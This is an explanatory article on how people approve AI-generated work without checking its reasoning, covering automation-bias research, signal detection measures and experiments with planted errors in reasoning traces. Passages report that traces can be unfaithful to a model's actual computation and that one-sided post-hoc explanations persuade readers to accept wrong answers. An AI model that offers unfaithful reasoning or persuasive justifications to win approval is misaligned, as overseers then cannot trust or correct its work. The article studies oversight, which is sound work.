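# How people come to approve AI work without following its reasoning

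## What it means to review an output without reconstructing its logic

Generative AI systems write memos, code, spreadsheet formulas and plans, and the person who requested the work usually has to decide whether it is fit to use. That person can work through the reasoning or judge how the finished piece reads, and an onlooker may not be able to tell which they are doing. Research on the difference comes from several decades of human factors work on pilots and plant operators who supervise automatic equipment, and from newer experiments and usage studies with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

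Suppose a purchasing manager needs 10,000 steel brackets and has quotes from two suppliers. She gives both quotes to an AI assistant and asks for a one-page recommendation. The memo includes a table listing Northfield at $4.20 a bracket, or $42,000 in total, and Harlow at $4.55, or $45,500 in total. It recommends Northfield, for a saving of $3,500. The memo doesn't mention that its comparison leaves out shipping. Harlow's price includes delivery, but a line at the bottom of Northfield's quote adds $6,200 for freight. Northfield therefore costs $48,200, which is $2,700 more than Harlow.

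The memo passes a surface review, which means judging an output by how it reads, looks or ends, without testing the steps that lead to it. The tone is professional, the table lines up, the totals are about the size she expected, and the recommended supplier has the lower total. She might even multiply $4.20 by 10,000 and get the right answer. Then she makes a light edit, which changes wording, tone, length or layout but leaves the claims and reasoning unchanged. She replaces "significantly cheaper" with "more cost-effective", cuts a sentence and adds the project code at the top, which makes the memo sound like her but doesn't add the missing freight.

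Reconstructing the logic means working out for oneself, from the inputs, whether each important step follows and whether any are missing. Here, she would start with the quotes and ask what it costs to get 10,000 brackets from each supplier to the warehouse, and whether the table includes all of that cost. She needn't redo the whole job, and the check would probably take her a few minutes.

Ordinary fact-checking could easily miss the fault, because every number on the page is correct. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, define verification as the behaviours by which users assess the accuracy, credibility and source quality of AI content, for example cross-referencing outside sources or checking cited references. A manager who compared each price with the quote it came from would find nothing wrong. (Their account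 of verification also takes in looking for alternative interpretations and disconfirming evidence, which gets closer to the missing freight.)

### Where the reasoning sits

Intermediate reasoning consists of the steps, assumptions, plan or calculation that produced an output or are presented as its explanation. Workers see it in several forms, and the missing freight would look different in each.

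Some models write a reasoning trace, a text of steps that comes before the answer. A trace for the bracket memo might contain a line like "delivery terms differ, compare unit prices only", which would reveal the fault to anyone who read it. But many products show users only a summary of the trace, which could easily omit that line. A plan comes even earlier than the trace. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study how people review AI plans, describe a plan as the steps that a system proposes to execute to fulfil a request. The plan for the memo might be to collect unit prices, multiply them by quantity and rank the totals. This plan already leaves out freight, so a reviewer could catch the fault with little effort before any numbers exist.

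In a spreadsheet, the reasoning is a formula that multiplies price by quantity and leaves out freight. In software, it is a code change, meaning the lines an AI coding tool adds to or removes from a program. A change that computed supplier cost from the price field alone would run without an error message. In the memo, which is a draft argument, the reasoning is in the prose and the table, but neither states the mistaken assumption that price equals cost.

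### Accepting, editing, approving

The reviewer habitually accepts the output as the basis of the work, edits it lightly, and approves it. Approval lets the output take effect. It can mean sending a memo to finance, signing a contract, merging a code change, or allowing an action proposed by an AI agent (a system that carries out steps on a user's behalf). The editing makes this habit hard to see from outside, because a manager who sends the memo has read it, spent time on it, and added her own words.

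People can easily overstate how common this kind of review is. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated classifier sorted the conversations by stakes and by what users mainly did with the output. At every level of stakes, only a minority of conversations involved mainly using the output unmodified, and the share fell from 21% on the lowest tier to 13% on the highest. Users most often reworked the output significantly, in 46% of conversations on the lowest tier, 60% on the second-highest and 52% on the highest. On the highest tier, which covers irreversible tasks and those with major public, financial or legal impact, users mainly asked for explanation or more detail in another 21% of conversations.

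That is real evidence against the idea that users copy, paste and move on. Shao and colleagues point out that the unmodified share is, if anything, too high, since people may edit after the chat ends. But the sample leaves out Anthropic's agentic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where users may approve work in a different way. The validation was also thin, because the researchers tuned each labelling scheme until it matched their own labels on a sample of ten conversations. And detecting that users reworked an output does not show that they checked it. *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?* (Lee and Yu, 2026) found that, among 44 students, those who adapted a chatbot's suggestions did not score significantly higher on evaluating information than those who accepted them.

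### Why a high approval rate proves little

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong and the reviewer could have caught the error. If freight had been missing from Northfield's quote and the manager had no way to find out about it, approving the memo would have been bad luck, not overreliance. Lau and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a tendency to depend on AI outputs more than their accuracy warrants. By that definition, a person can over-rely even when every output happens to be right. The narrower meaning is easier to measure because each case involves an identifiable error.

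Researchers measure a reviewer's accuracy with signal detection theory, a framework for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise when they are uncertain. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, where the signals to detect are inaccurate and unfair outputs. The two main measures are the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags.

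Take 100 memos like the one about brackets, and suppose 5 of them contain a fault. A careful reviewer might produce these results:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty memo (5) | 4 caught | 1 missed |
| Sound memo (95) | 2 false alarms | 93 rightly approved |

Her detection rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Her false alarm rate is 2 out of 95, about 2%. She approves 94 memos out of 100.

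A colleague who reads nothing and sends back six memos at random, to look diligent, approves the same 94 out of 100. But his six will include an average of 0.3 faulty memos, which gives him a detection rate of 6%.

The arithmetic holds generally. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × D + (1 − p) × F].

With p at 5%, a reviewer who never flags anything approves 100% of outputs, and a perfect reviewer, with D at 1 and F at 0, approves 95%. The difference is only five percentage points, and a few false alarms can obscure it. A company's report that its staff approve 97% of an AI tool's outputs is therefore compatible with almost any quality of review. To judge the review, someone would also need to know how many outputs were faulty and which of those the staff caught. In ordinary work usually nobody knows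 this, so researchers in many experiments plant the errors themselves.

The detection rate can also mislead on its own, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every fault. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, describes the usual remedy, which is to use the two rates to calculate sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells signal from noise, and bias is how readily they report a signal at all. A reviewer who has just received a stern email about AI mistakes may flag more memos, good and bad alike, without getting better at telling them apart.

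The false alarms also do harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as an intermediate standard for human oversight. Their most demanding standard, synergy, requires the overseer to intervene on wrong outputs and trust the system where it works well, so that human and AI together do better than either alone. By that standard, part of an overseer's job is to approve quickly when faults are rare and easy to fix.

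### Ironies and complacency

The concern that people approve work they have not followed is older than generative AI. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that a designer who automates a plant because its operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate. One of these is monitoring the automatic system and noticing when it goes wrong.

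Bainbridge thought people would be bad at monitoring. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour. Operators also monitor equipment poorly after it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic fix was to make them keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

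Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is applying its rules correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued that if people had to monitor the details, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, even where that was technically inefficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagreed with a decision could not trace back through the steps behind it to find where the disagreement began.

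Judging whether a decision looks acceptable is very close to surface review. But Bainbridge's operator had to keep up with a live process, while the purchasing manager can keep the memo on her desk all afternoon. She has time to reconstruct its reasoning, so the speed of the machine doesn't explain why she skips it. Reconstruction still takes significant effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

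*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later set of case studies, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Because the study relied on published cases, it was hard to tell how widespread they were.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two lines of research that had mostly run separately. These were on complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that a person assumes is working, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation bias produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. A reader of the bracket memo could make both, an error of commission by choosing Northfield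 on the memo's advice and an error of omission by never thinking about freight because the memo doesn't mention it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They gave attention a central role in both, which seems a better starting point for explaining a busy manager's approvals than laziness or gullibility. Still, their evidence came from alarms, cockpit aids and decision support systems, and the conclusion about training is strong enough to be worth testing again on chatbots. Researchers have since added terms for the newer setting, including "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's name for adopting an AI's answer with minimal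 scrutiny, as if it were one's own judgement.

### From single alerts to long documents

The systems in that older research mostly showed a person one alarm, diagnosis or recommended action at a time, and the person could agree or disagree with it. Ghosh and colleagues write that users of generative AI now have to interpret multi-step plans, lengthy drafts and structured reasoning, and judge whether the AI took a suitable approach. Ghosh and colleagues expect that people will accept such material uncritically when it looks coherent and plausible.

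Lau and colleagues argue that fluency makes this worse, because people take smooth, confident prose as a sign that the content is sound and feel less need to look further. A badly calibrated alarm doesn't give that cue. They also argue that the opacity of AI systems stops users from inspecting the premises, evidence and inferential steps that critical thinking traditionally examines. That is true of what happens inside the model but less true of the work itself. The purchasing manager can find the missing freight without knowing how the model produced the memo, as long as she has the two quotes.

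Long outputs are also hard to fit into the two-by-two table. An alarm is right or wrong, but a ten-page draft can be right on nine pages, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the tenth contains a fault or a judgement call. A missing step is even harder to score because no particular sentence is wrong. Experimenters avoid these problems by planting a definite error, but planted errors may be more clear-cut than the ones people meet at work.

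Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying it, and whether the available interventions work. An organisation can fail on any of these conditions and still have a person sign every document. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A finance director would be in that position if he were asked to give the bracket memo a second signature without seeing the quotes. He would not find the $6,200 in the memo, however closely he read it.

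## What reviewers do with the reasoning they are shown

The finance director can't tell from the bracket memo that freight is missing, so showing him the AI's reasoning trace might help. If the trace mentions that the delivery terms differ, he can send the memo back. But he could just as easily skim the trace, notice that delivery terms came up, and sign with more confidence than before.

Several experiments since 2025 have tested which of these things people do. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that most people have no established way of inspecting the steps in an AI's reasoning.

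### Planted errors in moral arguments

In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025, since revised), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 American crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) and showed each of them one item. The item contained a picture, a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning by a vision-language model (an AI that takes images as well as text), and a verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Each reader then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

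Park and colleagues planted the errors in reasoning chains that both an AI judge and human annotators had passed as sound. In each chain, they picked a sentence that the verdict depended on and changed it. To create an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote it to conflict with an earlier step, and to create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the altered chains and found the intended error in 95.8% of them. Some readers got an unaltered chain, and their responses give the false alarm rate.

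| Chain of reasoning | Readers who flagged an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations, which suggests that at least some of them read the steps. They caught only 39.4% of the omissions, and even that figure probably overstates how many they noticed. 15.5% of readers flagged chains with nothing wrong, so some of those who flagged a chain with an omission were presumably not reacting to the gap.

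It is unclear how this carries over to office work. The questionnaire asked outright whether the reasoning contained an error, which may have made readers more careful than they would be with a memo that arrives by email. On the other hand, they had no professional stake in the answer and lost nothing by being careless. Half of them finished in under 6.8 minutes. Park and colleagues describe the measure as capturing what a reader notices when skimming, and they don't claim that anyone went through the reasoning sentence by sentence.

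### Why a missing step is hard to see

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by comparing the text with the picture. With an omission, they have nothing to compare. To notice it, they have to know what the argument needs, and figuring that out is most of the work of reconstructing the argument. The freight missing from the bracket memo is an omission of this kind.

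People also often leave steps out of arguments, and listeners fill them in. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Park and colleagues suggest that readers took some gaps for points too obvious to mention and never asked whether the unstated premise was true. They concede that this complicates their measurement, because a few of the planted omissions may have been harmless shortcuts, and a reader who accepted one of those arguably did nothing wrong. However, excluding the borderline cases did not change the general pattern.

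AI models have this difficulty too. Park and colleagues put the same question to six vision-language models, which flagged 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. The wording of the question made a large difference. An AI judge caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when the instructions defined the three error types. In both cases it wrongly flagged 20% of error-free reasoning chains. When told to look specifically for a missing premise, it caught 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the error-free chains.

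Nobody in this study gave human readers the improved instructions, so we don't know whether people would gain as much. Park and colleagues also point out that whoever writes the instructions has to suspect the kind of error in advance.

Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that the six models produced without tampering. That ranking is more believable than the reported rates. Park and colleagues write that omissions accounted for roughly 56–68% of the chains they profiled, but a separate test of one of the models, GPT-5.2, found an error of any kind in only 23% of its chains under the same prompt.

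### Judging the steps by the verdict

Readers who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Readers who missed the error in a flawed reasoning chain rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7, close to the 4.21 from readers of a clean chain. Those who spotted the error rated their agreement at 3.30.

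These figures can't establish that agreement makes people stop looking for flaws, because finding a flaw may itself make a reader agree less. The experiment provides better evidence, since Park and colleagues also controlled the verdict. For each scenario, they made one version whose verdict matched the label in the source benchmark and one whose verdict did not. Readers mostly sided with the benchmark, so they were likely to reject the second version's verdict.

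| Chain of reasoning | Flagged when the verdict matched the benchmark | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

With a verdict they disliked, readers flagged more of everything, including the clean chains. Signal detection theory has a standard index for whether they also became better at telling flawed chains from sound ones:

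d′ = z(D) − z(F)

Here D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell the two apart. For omissions, the rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.25 when the verdict matched the benchmark and 0.56 when it did not. For contradictions, the values are 1.88 and 1.53. These values are rough because each percentage comes from roughly a hundred readers. An unwelcome verdict changed readers' bias, meaning how readily they reported an error, but did not visibly improve their sensitivity (d′) for any of the three error types.

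These readers have some reason to suspect the steps when the conclusion looks wrong, because an argument that reaches a false conclusion must have gone wrong somewhere. But this is still surface review, because the suspicion comes from how the argument ends. This check also works only for people who already have a view about the answer, and the purchasing manager asked because she had no idea which supplier was cheaper.

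Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, using hedges such as "might" and "seems" or confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Readers flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the drop was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, and they may well be right. However, the three percentages seem to include chains without errors, since their average of 46% is close to the average across all four kinds of chain and well below the 58% for flawed chains alone. Some of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

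### Exam questions the reader cannot solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used questions that, unlike moral verdicts, can be checked against an answer key. They took hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who would know the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems. The researchers wanted such participants because someone who can work out the answer doesn't need an explanation.

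Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace is available to researchers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and each good judgement added 25 cents to their pay. They were split into five groups of 25:

- One group saw the answer alone.
- Another saw the full trace before the answer.
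- Another saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial products display.
- Another saw a one-sided explanation, which a model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct.
- The last group saw a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the user has judged it correct:

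false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong, so someone who accepts two wrong answers and three right ones has a false trust of 40%. Accepting all eight answers gives 50%, as does tossing a coin, on average, so 50% is the baseline for the results. The table combines the paper's results on false trust with its results on right and wrong answers.

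| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

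The abstract calls reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The table doesn't support this for traces. Participants accepted 54% of the wrong answers both with and without a trace. They accepted about 75% of the right answers with a trace and about 60% without. (Another table in the paper has 76% and 61%.) Traces raised acceptance only for right answers, whereas text that merely persuaded people should have raised it for wrong answers too.

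Participants caught 46% of wrong answers with or without the trace, but the share of correct answers they flagged as wrong fell from about 40% to 25% when they had it. The d′ values calculated from each condition's rates are all low: 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.39 for the summary, 0.44 for the one-sided explanation, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.57 for the full trace.

The paper's significance tests compare every other condition with the two-sided explanation, so they don't test the trace against the answer alone. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace as with the two-sided explanation (p = .139), and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone (p = .156). The ratio between these is 1.0, so there is no sign that the trace led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did. For right answers, the corresponding figures were 1.57 and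 0.70, a ratio of 2.2 in favour of the trace, but the paper gives no p-value for this comparison. A rough interval for the 15-point gain runs from about 2 to 27 points, and even that is optimistic because it treats each participant's four responses as independent.

The trace may have been informative, but the study is too small to be sure. It seems safe to say that the trace didn't help people catch errors. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers after seeing every step that led to them.

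The charge of persuasion applies better to the one-sided explanation. Participants who read one accepted 58% of wrong answers, the most of any group, and only they did significantly worse on wrong answers than those who read the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.73, p = .017). Participants also rated the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of responses, the highest share in any condition, although a separate model had written it after the fact. Participants rated the actual trace helpful in only 56.5% of responses.

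Participants judged 86.7% of answers correct when they called the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. Their judgements were right 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and people who have just accepted an answer may be kinder to the text that came with it, so these figures don't establish that feeling helped makes people gullible.

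### What an argument on both sides achieved

The two-sided explanation only requires asking a model for the case against an answer as well as the case for it. People who saw it had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. They were also significantly more accurate than people who saw the answer alone, whose odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high (p = .032).

Palod and colleagues go further and call it the only condition that lowered false trust below the level for the answer alone, but in their table all four kinds of explanation did. They also call it the only one that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summary of the trace did too, by small margins.

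People were as accurate overall with the two-sided explanation as with the full trace (60.4%), though it made them reject more of both the wrong and the right answers, by about seven percentage points each. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, these effects cancel out, but at work they usually wouldn't. If 5% of answers were wrong and the rejection rates stayed the same, which they might not, then for every 300 answers, people given the two-sided explanation would catch roughly one more wrong answer and reject about 20 more right ones. That could be worthwhile for checking a drug dose, but probably not for checking the wording of a newsletter.

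An example in the paper suggests why readers rejected good answers. The AI solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was a list of mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but the AI had made none of them. A reader who can do the integral will quickly dismiss the list, but one who can't is left with a vague sense that something may be wrong.

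### Checking what is on the page

Explanations do help some people catch more errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's prediction. The model alone scored 60%. Participants who saw the explanation also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest rate of any group, but followed it on the rest.

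The material may explain the difference from the exam study. An LSAT question generally includes everything a person needs to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A high school graduate can't do that with an advanced chemistry problem. In the exam study, participants who said they could not solve a problem were right 58.9% of the time with a trace and 46.7% without. Those who said they knew the answer were right 63.6% of the time with a trace and 80.0% without. This last group was small and the figures are shaky, but the trace could conceivably have hindered people who were able to check the answer themselves.

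Layout also affects how well people review reasoning, and they don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 participants review GPT-5's work on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some formats set out a plan first or split the problem into subproblems, while the plainer ones ran straight through the steps. Participants preferred the plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding and locating errors in a plain chain of steps. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms on correct traces, and they had high trust in the work and little willingness to verify it. They apparently took a neat structure as a sign that someone had already checked the work.

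Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises, however. "Missing reasoning step" was one of the options participants could choose, but it was never the right one. So the study can't say whether a plan makes a gap easier to see. (Other researchers worry about how much effort long reasoning demands, and *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) describes displays that let readers move through the steps and inspect them.)

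### A trace may not show how the answer came about

So far we have treated a trace as an argument that a reader can assess. People also take it for a record of how the AI reached its answer, which is a separate claim. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lim and colleagues don't treat their own traces as records of what happened inside the model, citing earlier research that found some explanations were unfaithful to the factors that determined a model's predictions.

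Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can at least tell which steps in a reasoning trace influenced which later steps. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. Then they picked a target sentence in a trace, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target sentence again. The settings allowed no randomness, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence differed clearly in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

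Written out, with q for the problem and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ for the sentences before the target, an earlier sentence s꜀ influences the target if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where M is the next sentence that the model writes and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

Levy and colleagues turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target, and gave as a hint the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree took the test, with bonuses for the best scores. They averaged 29%, where guessing gives 25%, and the best scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants averaged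 37.8% on questions about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on those about Qwen-3.

One of their examples shows what went wrong. In a problem about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began its next sentence by considering what it should find first. A sensible reader would probably pick the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

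The example also shows the limits of the test. The distance is in the problem itself, so the model still has it after the sentence repeating it is deleted. Where two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, and the method will then record no influence from either. A change in the next sentence also needn't change the answer. People who picked the 60-metre sentence had followed the arithmetic but wrongly answered a question about the model's behaviour. The 29% is therefore a reason to doubt that reading a trace shows people how the model worked, but it isn't evidence that they can't check sums.

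### Reading a trace and reconstructing the logic

A person who reads a trace naturally asks whether each step sounds right after the one before, while a person who reconstructs the logic starts from the inputs. They can reach different verdicts on the same memo. The trace behind the bracket memo might contain the words "add freight for Northfield" while the table leaves freight out, and a director who was satisfied with the trace would then approve a wrong memo. The trace could also contain confused reasoning that didn't affect the table. Either way, he has to test the memo against the quotes.

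This would also account for much of what Park and colleagues found. Careful reading is enough to catch a contradiction, because both halves are in the text, but an omission is hard to find by reading alone. The exam study used problems that were beyond the participants, which made reconstruction almost impossible, and reading the full trace then left them no better at catching wrong answers than seeing only the answer.

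Seeing an AI's reasoning can even lead people to neglect things they know and the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared cases where people had the same information as the AI with cases where they had more. Showing the reasoning raised trust. When both had the same information, the extra trust made people modestly more accurate, because they relied on an AI that was good at the task. When people had extra information, those who saw the reasoning were more likely to over-rely on the AI and made less use of what only they knew.

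This happened even though the experimenters told participants that the AI lacked key information and had them decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. Short and long versions of the reasoning had similar effects. A purchasing manager who remembers last year's freight bill from Northfield is in the same position. She knows the one fact that would lead her to reject the recommendation, but a page of tidy steps about unit prices could make her less likely to use it.

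## How people decide whether to check

The purchasing manager could find the missing freight by opening two quotes. But if the bracket memo is one of thirty documents she receives that day, she may reasonably wonder whether to open the sources behind all of them. Checking takes time, most of the documents are probably fine, and some mistakes do little harm. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics to propose that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of the mind. People weigh what they would gain by engaging with a task against the effort it would take, and sometimes decide not to engage.

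### When a check pays for itself

We can write that comparison as a rule. A check is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if the error passes, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose 4% of reports contain an error, a check finds 60% of those errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. A check is then worth 4% × 60% × $500 = $12. If it takes $5 of a worker's time, she should do it. But she can only go by her own estimate of the error rate. If she thinks it is 1%, the check seems to be worth $3, and she will skip it.

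Her decision changes if her estimate of p falls below about 1.7%, and it would be hard for her to know whether p is above or below that figure. Fifty reports contain two errors on average if p is 4%, and usually one or none if p is 1%, and she would see those errors only if she had been checking.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version for a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. In the letters used here, the net gain from checking is

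p × d × [(b + ℓ) × r − k] − c

where b is the benefit of a good result, ℓ is the loss from a bad one, r is the chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of that attempt. The bracket takes the place of L. It shrinks if the worker is bad at the task or finds it slow, so she has less reason to look for errors that she couldn't easily fix.

Huang and colleagues also assume that d rises with effort, but by less with each extra bit of effort. A common formula for this is d = 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's skill at finding errors. In the example above, α would be about 0.18 per dollar of her time. If she believes p is 4%, her best choice is to spend about $7 on checking, which finds 73% of the errors. If she believes p is 1%, even the first dollar of checking returns only 84 cents, so she shouldn't check at all.

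This formula makes skimming look efficient, because checkers find the most errors with their earliest effort. Huang and colleagues base it on the trade-off between speed and accuracy and on theories of random search. It probably doesn't describe how people find missing steps.

Rereading the bracket memo, for instance, never reveals the freight. If a skim costs $1 and finds 5% of errors like this one, it is worth 4% × 5% × $500 = $1, so she only breaks even. She may also believe afterward that she has checked the memo.

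### Where the estimates come from

Fluent writing makes AI work seem less likely to contain errors without changing the actual chance of error, so readers see less reason to check. Advertising can have the same effect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often an AI agent should pause for a user's confirmation, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop checking altogether.

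People also generalise from tasks where the AI did well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that is good at detecting pneumonia on chest scans. Users may assume that it has general diagnostic skill, though its success may not carry over to rarer diseases or unusual cases.

A confident wrong answer can make people doubt their own ability to check. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant called the AI a "gaslighter". The researchers thought some inexperienced students had trusted the AI and then doubted their own knowledge when it was confidently wrong.

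How hard it is to check AI work depends a lot on where a person works. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference sources among the things that slow verification. Workers also have limited effort. *PA-User* (2026) simulates users who accept, verify or discard each item according to their trust, the stakes and their remaining effort. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple everyday explanations. If the stakes are zero everywhere, the simulated users accept everything, and the rule gives the same result when L is zero.

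### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave's January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance) on how people use an AI whose answers may be wrong. The experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The tasks came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

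Participants with AI access could use or ignore a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People with the chatbot never opened the chat on nearly half of their puzzles, and their scores include those puzzles.

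In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three studies, people who consulted it accepted 73.2% of its wrong answers. That pooled figure includes people who worked against a clock and people who earned money for correct answers.

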